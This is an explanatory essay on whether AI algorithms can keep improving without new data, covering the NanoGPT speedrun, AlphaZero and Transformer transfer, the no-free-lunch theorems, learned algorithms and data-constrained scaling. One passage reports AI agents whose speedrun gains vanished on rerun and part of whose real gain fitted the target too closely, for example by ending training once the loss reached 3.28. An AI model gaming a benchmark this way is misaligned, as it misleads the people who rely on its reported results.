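The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest that began in 2024, is close to a direct test of how much algorithms can improve when the data stays the same. Contestants train a small language model, originally with 124 million parameters, on web text from the FineWeb dataset. The model must reach a loss of 3.28 on held-out text, which is equivalent to choosing among about 27 equally likely tokens. The fastest training run on eight Nvidia H100 chips wins.

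According to the contest's description, copied in Ecosyste.ms' *Modded-NanoGPT*, contestants may change nearly everything except the streams of training and test tokens. The test always uses the same 10,485,760 tokens. Because the loss varies from run to run, contestants must submit enough runs to show, at a significance level of 1%, that their average loss meets the target.

| Date | Record time | Speed-up since the start |
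| --- | --- | --- |
| May 2024 | 45 minutes | 1 |
| October 2024 | 24.9 minutes | 1.8 |
| November 2024 | 5.03 minutes | 9 |
| February 2025 | 3.0 minutes | 15 |
| March 2026 | 85.6 seconds | 32 |
| June 2026 | 77.3 seconds | 35 |

The June 2026 time comes from a post by Wang (2026), who credits it to Recursive, a group that uses AI to improve AI. The previous record was 79.7 seconds.

The contest rewards speed, but in its first months nearly all the speedup came from using less data. According to Ecosyste.ms, the starting program needed 10 billion tokens to reach the target, and the program of February 2025 needed 0.73 billion. The number of tokens fell 14-fold and the time 15-fold. Computation must have fallen by a similar factor, since it is roughly proportional to tokens for a model of fixed size. Another contest tests data efficiency more directly by fixing the data and leaving computation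 unlimited. For the period since OpenAI trained the original GPT-2 in 2019, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, cites two analyses that put the reduction in computation needed at a factor of 1.6 to 1.7 a year.

All of this used at most a thousandth of the text in a frontier model's training set. Failed ideas used the same text, and contributors told METR (2026) that they spent most of their time on those. METR estimates that the first 82 records took about 1,650 hours of human work. While the record fell from three minutes to one and a half, each further 1% reduction kept taking about 16 hours. These figures are rough, since they rest on interviews with two contributors and on an AI model's guesses about the rest. Still, if the fixed text had been holding people back, we would expect the hours per 1% to have risen.

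### Did the contestants only learn the test?

The contest uses one text and one target, which encourages adaptive overfitting, and its founder, Keller Jordan, accepts that some of the methods probably won't work for larger models. Others have spread well beyond the contest. The best known is Muon, an optimiser that first appeared in the third record. The developers of two much larger language models, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, later adopted it. Muon's creators had settled many of its details in a similar contest on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small photographs.

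The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, whose program supplied the 45-minute starting point, has moved many of the contest's improvements into nanochat, another of his projects. In a post quoted by Willison (2026), he reports beating GPT-2's score on a group of 22 evaluations for about $73 of computing. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019. Cheaper chips and better training text account for part of that difference, but gains on 22 evaluations can't come from fitting 10 million tokens of FineWeb.

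The contest's description also reports that in October 2024 contestants used the methods of the time to train a larger model, with 1.5 billion parameters. The model matched GPT-2 on a test of common sense at 2.5 times lower cost than Karpathy's program. The record for the small model was then about 3.5 times faster than at the start. The comparison is loose, because one figure measures money and the other time, but it suggests that most of the improvement, though not all, carried over to a model twelve times larger.

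Chance is a more immediate danger than the test set. If a contestant tries 650 equally good variants once each, the luckiest will typically look about three standard deviations better than average. METR saw this when it let AI agents work on the March 2026 record, spending up to $10,000 on each. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but the gains vanished when METR ran their programs again. Two newer models found real improvements, about 1.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 1% for GPT-5.5, which tried roughly 650 variants. The contest's maintainer judged that a little over half of that speed-up was worth keeping. Some of the rest fitted the target too closely, for example by ending training as soon as the loss reached 3.28.

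Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* describes a larger trial on a version of the contest that counts training steps. The company gave 18 AI models the same read-only data set, no internet access and up to eight days per run, for a total of 153 runs. To claim a record, an agent had to train its program eight times on fixed random seeds (the numbers that determine a run's random choices) and get an average loss below 3.27859. The margin below 3.28 leaves about a one-in-a-thousand chance of passing by luck alone. That implies that the loss varies between single training runs with a standard deviation of about 0.0013, so showing an improvement half as large would take about four times as many training runs, and therefore more computing time.

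In 42 of the runs, the better agents discovered that the difference between two programs is less noisy when both are trained with the same seed. This let them detect smaller improvements with the same amount of compute, much as two networks are easier to compare on the same test examples. The best agent, running on Claude Fable 5, reduced the number of steps from 3,290 to 2,726, compared with 2,600 for the latest human claim. Prime Intellect says that no run produced a fundamentally new method.

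### Algorithms that need no data set

For some algorithms, an exact check can replace data altogether. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind system in which language models propose changes to a program. An automatic evaluator runs and scores each version, and the models then propose changes to the best ones.

One of AlphaEvolve's discoveries was a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications. The schoolbook method takes 64, and Volker Strassen's 1969 method takes 49 when applied twice. Anyone can verify the new method by expanding the algebra and checking every entry of the product. This check covers all such matrices at once, so it doesn't rely on a sample of test matrices that the method could overfit.

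The same system made a routine used in training Google's Gemini models 23% faster, which reduced their total training time by about 1%. The evaluator only has to compare the new routine's output with the old one's and measure how long it takes to run. This kind of search can continue without new information from outside the data centre, but it only makes an existing calculation faster. A similar check can't establish that an optimiser will learn English from fewer examples, because that depends on what English is like.

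In one intermediate case, a program generates the training data and people collect only the test data. *Speedrunning Tabular Foundation Model Pretraining* describes a contest to train a network that makes predictions from tables, such as a company's sales records. The network must reach a fixed score on a sample from a standard collection of tables. Contestants cut the training time from 74 minutes to 0.92 minutes and used 22 times fewer generated data sets.

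### Does invention itself take data?

In an essay for Forethought, Davidson argues that researchers can run more experiments without more data: "You can use the same data in each experiment." He is answering the objection that software has improved only because researchers ran exponentially more experiments, which took exponentially more computing and data. He accepts that the experiments took exponentially more computing. Some improvements do work better in training runs that use more computing and data. He thinks this dependence on scale could prevent a software intelligence explosion, but he classes it as a shortage of computing.

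The speedrun supports him on experiments, since its eighty-odd records and many more failed attempts all used the same text. Herbie Bradley replies that the history of machine learning suggests people needed data to come up with the ideas for new algorithms in the first place.

Image recognition gives some support to both views. In 1989 LeCun and colleagues trained a convolutional network, an architecture that detects the same small patterns anywhere in an image, on 7,291 handwritten digits. Inventing it took little data. For photographs, though, most researchers preferred other methods until 2012, when Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton trained a large convolutional network on 1.2 million ImageNet pictures. It won that year's contest with an error rate of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up. Faster chips were also necessary, so a lack of data doesn't explain the whole delay. But a researcher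 who had only the digits could not have seen how much better the architecture would be at recognising photographs. Thousands of later experiments reused ImageNet.

That history suggests that researchers need new data for each new kind of problem, not for each experiment. Bradley's point is stronger if it also covers the knowledge that researchers bring. METR classified the first 77 speedrun records by where their ideas came from. Techniques that contestants took directly from papers or software libraries made training 6.7 times faster, adaptations of earlier work contributed another factor of 3, and ideas that originated in the contest contributed a factor of 1.6. Contestants could test and combine the borrowed ideas using only the contest's fixed text, but other people had developed those ideas using many other data sets.

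Contestants kept finding original ideas after they had used the ones that were easy to borrow. A third of the records set between January 2025 and March 2026 came from original ideas, compared with one of the first 20. One prolific contributor told METR that he rarely reads papers and instead looks for oddities in the trained model's weights or the test text. METR estimates that a 1% gain takes about eight times as much work with an original idea as with a copied one. Nobody has measured whether a more varied collection of data would make original ideas easier to find.

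## Does an algorithm found on one kind of data work on another?

The speedrun contestants found their faster training methods on one body of web text. Davidson's argument requires algorithms to transfer much further, from digital tasks, often simulated, to jobs in the outside world. In his essay for Forethought, he supports it with the examples of AlphaZero, the Transformer and the human brain. The original AlphaZero and Transformer papers record what the designers had to change for a new domain and how much data it required.

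### One algorithm for three board games

AlphaGo Zero learned Go by playing against itself. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) extended its method to chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess in which captured pieces can return to the board. In the resulting program, AlphaZero, a network takes a position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of the final result. A search procedure uses these outputs to explore continuations and pick a move. Training shifts the network's probabilities towards the moves the search ranked highest, and its estimate towards the result of the game.

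AlphaZero used the same architecture and settings for chess, shogi and Go, except that the random noise that makes it try unusual moves was scaled to the typical number of legal moves in each game. Each game also had its own encoding of the board and moves, based on its rules, and its own network trained from random weights. In matches of 100 games, AlphaZero beat the chess program Stockfish with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses. It beat the shogi program Elmo 90–8 with two draws, and a version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days 60–40.

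*Learning to Play* (2026) calls it surprising that one architecture can play all three games. Go suits a convolutional network because its rules are the same all over the board and depend on neighbouring points. Chess suits one less well, because a pawn can move two squares only from its starting row and a queen can cross the board in one move.

But before the algorithm transferred from Go to chess and shogi, its designers had made it more general with those games in mind. A Go position stays valid when rotated or reflected, so AlphaGo Zero turned each position into eight training examples. That fails in chess, where pawns move only forward, so Silver and colleagues dropped it for chess, shogi and Go alike. They also made the program allow for draws, which the Go version had ignored.

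The three games are also alike in having two players, a fully visible board, exact rules that the search can simulate, and a clear result. Success in such games doesn't guarantee success on tasks that look easier. *Exploration–Exploitation Mechanisms in Recurrent Neural Networks and Human Learners* cites work by Wauthier and colleagues in which deep RL agents did no better than chance in a T-maze, a simple maze used in research on animal learning.

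Reusing AlphaZero's algorithm for another game did not save any data either. Each training run took 700,000 steps of 4,096 positions, or about 2.9 billion positions in total, and 5,000 chips generated the games. AlphaZero is good evidence that one algorithm can work on several related tasks, but not that the algorithm could learn a new task from few examples.

### From translation to images

Vaswani and colleagues designed the Transformer in 2017 for machine translation. Its central operation, attention, combines information from every pair of tokens in the input, so the computation required grows with the square of the input's length. Treating each pixel of a 224 by 224 image as a token would give 50,176 tokens and about 2.5 billion pairs, far too many to handle this way.

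Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, solved this by cutting the image into 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels, which leaves about 38,000 pairs. Each patch is a list of 768 numbers (256 pixels in three colours). The network multiplies the list by a learned matrix, adds a learned vector that marks the patch's position, and passes the result to a standard Transformer as if it were a word. Very little else had to change, and the group copied two of their three model sizes directly from BERT, a language model.

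The Vision Transformer needed a large amount of data to outperform convolutional networks. After pre-training on the 1.3 million images of ImageNet, it scored a few percentage points below convolutional networks of similar size. After pre-training on 303 million images from a private Google collection, the largest version reached 88.55% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 87.54% for a large convolutional network trained on the same collection. In a more controlled test, the researchers trained a small Vision Transformer and a convolutional network that needed about the same computation on random subsets of the collection. The Transformer did much worse than the convolutional network with 9 million images and better with 90 million or more.

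Every layer of a convolutional network is built on the assumptions that nearby pixels are related and that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears. The Vision Transformer has almost no such assumptions built in. It has to learn even the layout of the image patches from the data, and after training, the position vectors of neighbouring patches had become similar. With enough training images, the lack of assumptions was no longer a handicap, and the Transformer matched the accuracy of convolutional networks while using two to four times less computation.

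Touvron and colleagues cut the amount of data again in *Training data-efficient image transformers* (2020), making a Vision Transformer competitive with convolutional networks using ImageNet alone. They trained it on many altered copies of each picture and had it imitate a convolutional network. Both methods use training to supply knowledge about pictures that the architecture leaves out.

The versions for sound and robots follow the same pattern. *AST: Audio Spectrogram Transformer* (Gong, Chung and Glass, 2021) converted sound into a spectrogram, an image of the frequencies present at each moment, and cut that into patches. It started from a network pre-trained on ImageNet photographs, because Transformers need more data than convolutional networks. For robot control, *RT-1* (Brohan and colleagues, 2022) turned camera images and written instructions into tokens. It divided each component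 of the arm's movement into 256 steps, so that the network could output movements as tokens too. The network was trained on about 130,000 demonstrations, which took 13 robots 17 months to record.

Davidson is therefore right that the Transformer transfers widely. In each new domain, engineers mainly had to find a way to cut the input into tokens. But the transfer by itself didn't reduce the amount of data the Transformer needed.

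### Do better image architectures stay better?

AlphaZero and the Transformer are famous because they transferred, so we can't use them to estimate how often algorithms fail to transfer. A fairer test is to rank a group of architectures on one data set and check whether the ranking holds on others.

In *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, Kornblith, Shlens and Le (2018) compared the ImageNet accuracy of each of 16 convolutional networks with its average accuracy on 12 other sets of images, including food, birds, cars, textures and flowers. A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect linear relationship between the two accuracies (after a standard transformation of the percentages), and 0 would mean no linear relationship.

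| How the network learned the new task | Correlation with ImageNet accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| ImageNet weights fixed, new classifier on top | 0.99 |
| ImageNet weights, then fine-tuning | 0.96 |
| Random weights, all 12 sets | 0.55 |
| Random weights, the five sets with more than 10,000 training images | 0.86 |
| Random weights, the seven smaller sets | 0.29, not statistically significant |

The high figures at the top reflect both the architecture and its pretrained weights, since a better ImageNet architecture also produces better ImageNet weights. Training from random weights tests the architecture alone, and in those tests the relationship was strong only on the larger datasets. ImageNet accuracy did not predict accuracy well on the smaller datasets, which are closer to tasks with little data.

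Two of the smaller datasets gave Davidson's distinction some direct support. On a set of car models, the best network reached 92.7% from random weights and 93.3% from ImageNet weights. On a set of aircraft, the figures were 88.8% and 89.0%. The ImageNet weights barely helped, but the architectures that did better on ImageNet also did better on cars and aircraft. Kornblith and colleagues summarise this as "Architectures transfer well across tasks even when weights do not."

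The same experiments also tested four training choices that the designers of one family of networks had adopted, among them dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. These choices changed ImageNet accuracy by less than one percentage point. But when the group kept the resulting weights fixed and used them on other images, the choices hurt performance by about as much as the gap between the worst and best architectures in the study. The harm was much smaller after fine-tuning. Dropout doesn't look specific to ImageNet, so nobody could have spotted the problem by reading the code.

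All 12 sets consist of ordinary photographs, and transfer gets less reliable as the data becomes less like them. *Is it Enough to Optimize CNN Architectures on ImageNet?* (Tuggener, Schmidhuber and Stadelmann, 2021) trained 500 architectures on ImageNet and on eight sets from a range of fields. Which architecture worked best depended heavily on the data, and on some sets the architectures that did better on ImageNet tended to do worse. *Does Progress on ImageNet Transfer to Real-World Datasets?* (Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt, 2023) used six sets collected for practical problems, such as identifying animals in pictures from automatic cameras. On several of them, models with higher ImageNet accuracy did not consistently do better. *CheXtransfer* (Ke and colleagues, 2021) compared 16 architectures on chest X-rays and found no relationship between their accuracy on ImageNet and their performance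 on the X-rays, whether or not the models started from ImageNet weights.

These studies compare networks that were all fairly good already. Convolutional networks were a large advance over earlier methods, and they spread from photographs to X-rays and satellite images. It seems plausible that large improvements usually transfer while small ones often don't, because many small ones only fit the benchmark better. If so, an automated laboratory that made hundreds of small gains on one collection of tasks could lose much of that improvement on others.

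### What the no-free-lunch theorems rule out

The no-free-lunch theorems are a well-known mathematical argument that no learning algorithm can be better than another in general. David Wolpert proved in 1996 that all learning algorithms have the same average accuracy on examples outside their training set, if the average weights every possible task equally. He and William Macready published a similar theorem for search and optimisation in 1997.

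A small example shows why the theorem is true. There are 1,024 possible pictures made of ten pixels that are each black or white, and a task assigns a yes or a no to each picture. If the training set gives the answers for 1,000 of them, the other 24 answers can come out in 2^24 ways, or about 17 million, all consistent with the training set. For each of the 24 pictures, the right answer is yes in half of these cases and no in the other half. Averaged over all these cases, any algorithm will therefore be right half the time, the same as random guessing.

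The theorem assumes that every possible task is equally likely, and almost all possible tasks are noise. The example has 2^1024 possible tasks. Fewer than 2^101 of them follow a rule that can be described in 100 bits or fewer, which is less than one part in 2^923 of the total. Nearly all the rest can only be described by a long list of answers. Nobody is trying to learn tasks like that, and no amount of data would help.

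Real tasks come from the tiny remainder, and they share structure because the same world produces them. In that world, causes are local, the same parts recur in different places, and a few factors explain most of what happens. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases in Machine Learning* (2023), Goldblum and colleagues argue that neural networks favour simple patterns in general, and show that even architectures designed for images can pick up regularities in data from unrelated fields.

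The theorem is still right that an algorithm beats chance only when its assumptions fit the task. Some assumptions, such as a preference for simple rules, fit nearly every task, while others fit fewer. AlphaGo Zero could turn each example into eight because the Go board is symmetric, but most of the extra examples would be false in chess. The assumptions in a convolutional network are only approximately true, so they improved its results with 9 million training photographs but limited them with 90 million.

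This creates a difficulty for Davidson, because one of the main ways to learn from fewer examples is to assume more about the task, and the more an algorithm assumes, the fewer tasks it suits. He says the algorithm shouldn't look highly specialised to its original domain, but specialisation can be hard to see, as the dropout result shows. The human brain is the best reason to think that high sample efficiency and wide use can go together.

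### When the algorithm itself is trained

People designed all the algorithms discussed so far in this section. In meta-learning, training adjusts the learning algorithm based on how well it does across many tasks. The algorithm is then also a trained network, with the tasks as its training data. *Modelling cognitive flexibility with deep neural networks* describes the result as a "prior" over tasks, meaning a built-in expectation of what new tasks will be like. If trained networks do badly on data unlike their training data, learned algorithms may also do badly on tasks unlike the ones they were trained on.

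The most impressive learned algorithm so far is DiscoRL, which Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind described in *Nature*. A reinforcement learning (RL) agent needs an update rule that turns its recent experience into changes to its weights. Researchers normally write this rule as equations, but DiscoRL learns it using a second neural network, the meta-network.

1. The meta-network starts with random weights, so at first it gives the agents useless updates.
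2. Many agents practise at once, each in its own environment, and all of them update their weights with the same meta-network.
3. The system measures how well the agents do and calculates how a small change to the meta-network would have improved their performance.
4. It makes that change, and the process repeats.

The agents also make predictions whose meaning the designers did not define. The meta-network learned to use them, and some turned out to predict large rewards.

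Oh and colleagues learned one rule, Disco57, from 57 Atari video games and tested it without changes on two other collections, ProcGen (16 environments) and DMLab-30 (30 environments). They then added those 46 environments to the training set and learned a second rule, Disco103. They tested both rules on three more games, Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban, which were not in either training set. DiscoRL beat or matched the best existing methods on several of these benchmarks, although the new games differ greatly from Atari in what the agent sees and can do. They report that results improved as they increased the number, diversity and complexity of the training environments.

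The rule transferred well, partly because the tasks were varied. There were only about a hundred environments, though each could supply as much practice as the computers could run. All of them were simulated, which fits Davidson's argument, but people had designed them to be interesting games with a score.

It isn't clear whether environments that are easier to produce would be enough. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020), an earlier paper in the same line of research as DiscoRL, reports that a rule learned only from toy environments reached "non-trivial performance" on Atari. In *GREMLIN*, Gaspard (2026) applied DiscoRL's method to 16 environments made of randomly generated neural networks, screened once for suitability. He leaves open whether longer training on such environments could produce a competitive rule.

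Learned optimisers have a more mixed record. In *VeLO* (2022), Metz and colleagues trained a small network to act as an optimiser, turning the slope of the loss into changes to the weights. The training covered a wide variety of tasks and took about 4,000 months of computing on Google's TPU chips. VeLO did well on many new tasks without any tuning, but less well on networks much larger than those in its training. Rezk and colleagues re-examined it in 2023 and found that it did need some tuning and was not reliably better than ordinary optimisers. In *Celo* (2025), Moudgil and colleagues reported better transfer after only 24 hours of training on a GPU. They attribute this to changes in the optimiser's design and training. Adding training tasks is therefore not the only way to make a learned algorithm more general.

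With in-context learning, researchers can measure more cleanly how many training tasks a network needs before it can handle new ones. Raventós and colleagues, in *Pretraining Task Diversity and the Emergence of Non-Bayesian In-Context Learning for Regression* (2023), trained a small Transformer on very simple tasks. Each task is a hidden list of eight numbers that determines how eight inputs combine into an output, and the network has to work out the combination from a few examples. When trained on few tasks, the network learned to guess which of them the examples came from, and failed on new ones. Beyond roughly 16,000 tasks, it could handle new tasks about as well as ridge regression, the standard statistical method for this problem. Training longer on a small set of tasks didn't have the same effect.

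The threshold will differ for other kinds of task, and nobody knows where it would lie for something like office work. But a program can generate some kinds of task by the million. Hollmann and colleagues trained TabPFN, a network that makes predictions from tables, on millions of artificial tables (*Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*, *Nature*, 2025). With its weights then fixed, it beat the best earlier methods on real tables of up to 10,000 rows. This is close to what Davidson has in mind, since the learning algorithm came from artificial tasks and works with small amounts of real data. However, the generator's designers wrote it to imitate the ways real tables arise, and they used real tables to test whether they had succeeded.

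### Can anyone judge a general algorithm without real jobs?

Reed doubts that automated researchers confined to a data centre could pick the best general algorithm without a varied set of real problems to test candidates on. The human brain evolved in response to such a set.

Scores on artificial tests may not fill the gap. Reed points to SWE-bench, a set of automatically marked programming problems. He says the people who maintain the software would reject almost half of the AI-written solutions that pass. Researchers who relied on the score could therefore raise it without producing more usable code, and could pick the wrong algorithm. When Recht and colleagues rebuilt the ImageNet test, the models kept their ranking, but the new test used the same kind of photographs and labels as the old one. Reed is worried about tests that measure something other than success at the job.

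Davidson replies that researchers could develop a learning algorithm on some digital tasks, test it on very different ones and on a few real-world ones, and keep going until they find one that transfers. For example, they might develop it on coding and mathematics and test it on the game World of Warcraft, specialised accounting software and old government computer systems. If it transfers between tasks that different, he thinks it will probably also transfer to physical and commercial work. He adds that evolution never selected the brain for its ability to transfer, whereas AI companies would measure transfer directly and aim for it.

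Davidson and Reed both appeal to evolution, but the example is weaker than either suggests. It supports Davidson in that the brain can learn string theory, which played no part in its evolution. But people invented mathematics, writing and the professions for other people to learn, and forms that brains couldn't master would never have caught on. The things people have learned were therefore partly selected to suit the brain's learning algorithm. The brain also evolved among real and varied problems, as Reed says, so its evolution can't show that simulated problems would have been enough.

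DiscoGen, a program that generates research tasks for AI agents, is the closest thing to a trial of Davidson's procedure. In *Procedural Generation of Algorithm Discovery Tasks in Machine Learning*, Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2026) had agents write parts of a learning algorithm, such as the loss function or the optimiser, and test them on some data sets. They then used the finished algorithm to train networks on data sets the agents had never seen, and compared it with a standard algorithm written by people. The table gives Elo ratings, which rise when an algorithm wins more of its comparisons.

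| Source of the algorithm | Data sets used in development | Hidden data sets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard algorithm | 1129 | 1144 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1031 | 998 |
| Devstral 2 | 948 | 928 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 892 | 931 |

No agent matched the standard algorithm overall, and for two of the three the gap was wider on the hidden data. By the usual Elo formula, the best agent would win about 36% of comparisons with the standard algorithm on the development data and 30% on the hidden data. Some failures were crude, such as code that worked only on inputs the same size as those in the development sets. The algorithms' ranking also changed between data sets, even within one task. All three models date from 2025, so newer ones may do better, but the results show that algorithms can do worse on new data, the loss Davidson's procedure is meant to catch.

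A second experiment by Goldie and colleagues supports the procedure itself. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 improve the DeepSeek agent's instructions over 30 rounds, using either one task throughout or a larger selection. On hidden data from fields covered during tuning, the agent's rating was 965 with one task and 1067 with 30 tasks. In fields not covered during tuning, the ratings were 983 and 1024. More variety helped in both cases, although the intervals for the second pair overlap. The instructions tuned on one task contained advice specific to that task, while those tuned on 30 focused more on general principles.

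DiscoGen can produce about 99 billion tasks, but it makes them by recombining at most 97 data sets and simulated environments, and 98% of the tasks are in multi-agent reinforcement learning. A laboratory could generate any number of these tasks without learning how an algorithm handles a new kind of data or environment.

The same concern applies to digital tasks as a whole. Accounting software and World of Warcraft look very different, but in both a computer can give quick feedback and restart the task any number of times. In much real work the feedback is slow and ambiguous, and nobody can run the same situation twice. An algorithm could pass every digital test and still depend on conditions that all the tests share. Davidson's few real tasks are therefore essential to his procedure, and the strength of his argument depends on the laboratory's access to them.

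A laboratory may not need many jobs to test an algorithm. By the Hoeffding formula from the previous section, it needs about 184, drawn at random from the kind it cares about, to estimate one finished algorithm's average score to within ten points with 95% confidence. It needs about 46 to estimate the score to within twenty points, which is enough to recognise a very large improvement. A company with ordinary customers could arrange that, so Reed's objection is strongest against a laboratory that is completely cut off, which Davidson doesn't assume. Testing repeatedly is harder, because an algorithm revised in response to its results needs new jobs for a fair test. If it takes three months to find out whether a job was done well, the laboratory gets four such rounds a year, however fast its researchers think.

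## How far can a better algorithm make up for missing data?

Davidson's argument also requires that a better algorithm reduce the data needed for each new task. Researchers have begun to measure how large this reduction can be by giving a learner a fixed amount of text and as much computation as it can use. Most of these experiments concern pre-training.

### Reading the same text again

The simplest way to get more out of a text is to train on it more than once. Researchers call each full pass an epoch. A second epoch helps because the network changes its weights only slightly in response to each example, so it doesn't learn all it could the first time. After many epochs, though, the network starts to memorise the training text. Its loss on that text keeps falling while its loss on held-out text rises, which is known as overfitting.

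Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models to measure how much repeated data helps. In one comparison, they trained a model with 8.7 billion parameters on four passes over 44 billion tokens. Its held-out loss was only 0.5% higher than that of a model of the same size trained on one pass over 178 billion different tokens.

The group then adapted the Chinchilla formula. For U unique tokens and R epochs, they replaced the number of training tokens with an effective number:

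D' = U + 15·U·(1 − e^(−(R−1)/15))

The constant 15 comes from fitting the formula to their experiments.

| Epochs | Effective size of the text, compared with one epoch |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 3.7 |
| 16 | 10.5 |
| 44 | 15.1 |
| Unlimited | 16 |

In this formula, extra epochs can become useless but never harmful, although they can make real networks worse. Some models that Muennighoff and colleagues trained for 44 epochs had a loss that rose midway through training and ended much higher than the formula predicted.

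Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, therefore added a separate penalty for overfitting. The simplest version of their formula is

L = E + A/N^a + B/(U·R)^b + P·(R−1)·N/U.

The first three terms are the Chinchilla formula, with repeated tokens counted as if they were new. The last term is the penalty, which grows with the number of extra epochs and parameters per unique token, since a larger network can memorise more. P is a constant fitted to the experiments.

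The group trained the model that each formula predicted would be best, using 500 million unique tokens and the same amount of computation. They measured each model's perplexity, which is the number of equally likely options that would leave it as uncertain about the next token, so lower is better. The Chinchilla formula's model had 700 million parameters, trained for 10 epochs and reached a perplexity of 20.4. The 2023 formula's model had 950 million parameters, trained for 7 epochs and reached 19.3. The model from a fuller version of the new formula had 2.2 billion parameters, trained for 3 epochs and reached 17.7.

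Newer measurements support the penalty. In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, Chai and Xiong (2026) found that the harm from repetition, compared with using fresh text, was almost proportional to the same ratio, (R−1)·N/U. A token read a second time was worth 87% to 102% of a new one. On average, repeated tokens fell to half the value of new ones after four or five epochs in models trained on up to 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten epochs at 300 tokens per parameter. Of the repeated runs they could compare with a single pass over the same text, about a quarter did worse.

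Chai and Xiong predict that, with 500 million unique tokens, loss is lowest for a model of 164 million parameters trained for 5.3 epochs. Using more computation to enlarge the model or train for more epochs would raise the loss. However, they used the same training recipe throughout. Lovelace and colleagues reduced the penalty P by about 70% by changing only the weight decay. The point at which more training on the same text stops helping therefore depends partly on the learning algorithm.

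### Getting more out of 200 million tokens

In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) asked how low the loss could go if text were scarce and computation unlimited. They used 200 million tokens of web text, Patel's figure for a human childhood. With ordinary training methods, making the network larger soon stopped helping. A network with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million, even when each was trained for its best number of epochs. The lowest loss with these methods was 3.75.

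Their first improvement was stronger weight decay, which works like this:

1. The network reads a batch of text, and the optimiser adjusts the weights to reduce the loss.
2. The optimiser also shrinks every weight towards zero by a small fraction, equal to the step size times the weight-decay setting.
3. The process repeats with the next batch.

For the 300-million-parameter network, the highest step size was 0.003. At that step size, the usual weight-decay setting of 0.1 removes 0.03% of each weight per step, so a weight that training did not reinforce would halve in about 2,300 steps. The best setting was 1.6, which halves such a weight in about 145 steps. For the largest networks, the best setting was 3.2, about 30 times the usual value. The network tends to forget the wording of a single document because that wording reinforces the weights that store it only once per epoch, whereas a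 pattern that occurs throughout the text keeps reinforcing its weights.

With weight decay tuned in this way, larger networks always did better. The losses closely followed 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02, where N is the number of parameters in billions. The estimated limit for a single network of unlimited size is therefore 3.43, and the formula puts a network with 1.4 billion parameters within 0.04 of it.

Ensembling gets below that limit by combining several networks:

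1. Train several networks of the same size on the same text, each with different random starting weights and a different order of text.
2. Give all of them the same passage and collect their probabilities for the next token.
3. Average the probabilities and use the result as the prediction.

Suppose one network gives the correct token a probability of 50% and another gives it 10%. Their losses are 0.69 and 2.30, an average of 1.50. The averaged prediction gives the token 30%, for a loss of 1.20. Combining the networks helps because they overfit in different ways, and many of their individual errors cancel out. (Kim and colleagues average the logarithms of the probabilities and rescale them, which has a similar effect.)

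An ensemble of just three networks with 300 million parameters each did better than the limit for a single network. The estimated loss for an unlimited number of these networks was 3.34. Training each network for longer with weaker weight decay lowered that estimate to 3.27, even though the individual networks overfit more.

| Method | Lowest loss | Equally likely options |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary training, best size tested | 3.75 | 43 |
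| One network of unlimited size, tuned weight decay | 3.43 | 31 |
| Unlimited networks of 300 million parameters | 3.34 | 28 |
| The same, with settings chosen for the ensemble | 3.27 | 26 |
| Unlimited networks of unlimited size | 3.17 | 24 |

Ordinary training would need 5.17 times as much text to reach the loss of 3.17 in the last row. But nobody can train the ensemble in that row, and its loss is extrapolated from smaller ensembles. The best ensemble the group trained, with five networks of 1.4 billion parameters each, did as well as ordinary training would with 3.75 times as much text.

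An ensemble of eight networks costs eight times as much to run as one. Distillation avoids most of this cost by training a single network to imitate the ensemble:

1. Train the ensemble, which serves as the teacher.
2. Have the teacher generate a large amount of text.
3. Train a new network, the student, on a mixture of the real and the generated text.

A single 300-million-parameter network had a loss of 3.57, and an ensemble of eight had 3.32. A student the size of one member, trained on text generated by the ensemble, reached 3.36, which keeps 83% of the improvement. The generated text gives the student many more examples of the teacher's predictions, but no information about language beyond what the teacher got from the original 200 million tokens. A student also did better than its teacher when the teacher was a single network of the same size.

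Kim and colleagues also tried some of these methods on an extensively trained network, Meta's Llama 3.2 3B. They continued its pre-training on 4 billion tokens from a 73-billion-token set of mathematical web text. The table gives the average score on three mathematics tests.

| Further training | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| None | 24.3% |
| 4 billion tokens, usual settings | 30.6% |
| 4 billion tokens, smaller batches | 34.5% |
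| 4 billion tokens, smaller batches and several epochs | 35.8% |
| Ensemble of eight such networks | 40.6% |
| 73 billion tokens, usual settings | 39.2% |

The group describes this as a 17.5-fold improvement in data efficiency. The comparison favors their method because they improved the settings only for the smaller data set. Smaller batches alone added almost four points there and might also have helped with the full 73 billion tokens.

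### A contest without a clock

Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) describes early results from a contest that reverses the rules of the NanoGPT speedrun. Contestants get 100 million tokens of web text and unlimited computing time, and the lowest held-out loss wins.

The organisers convert each loss into a data-efficiency figure using a reference curve, which shows the losses of Karpathy's nanochat models after training on between 100 million and 2 billion tokens. An entry that matches the reference loss for a billion tokens counts as ten times as efficient. The claimed figure was 2.4 at launch and reached 10 within a few weeks, in March 2026, with an ensemble totalling 18 billion parameters.

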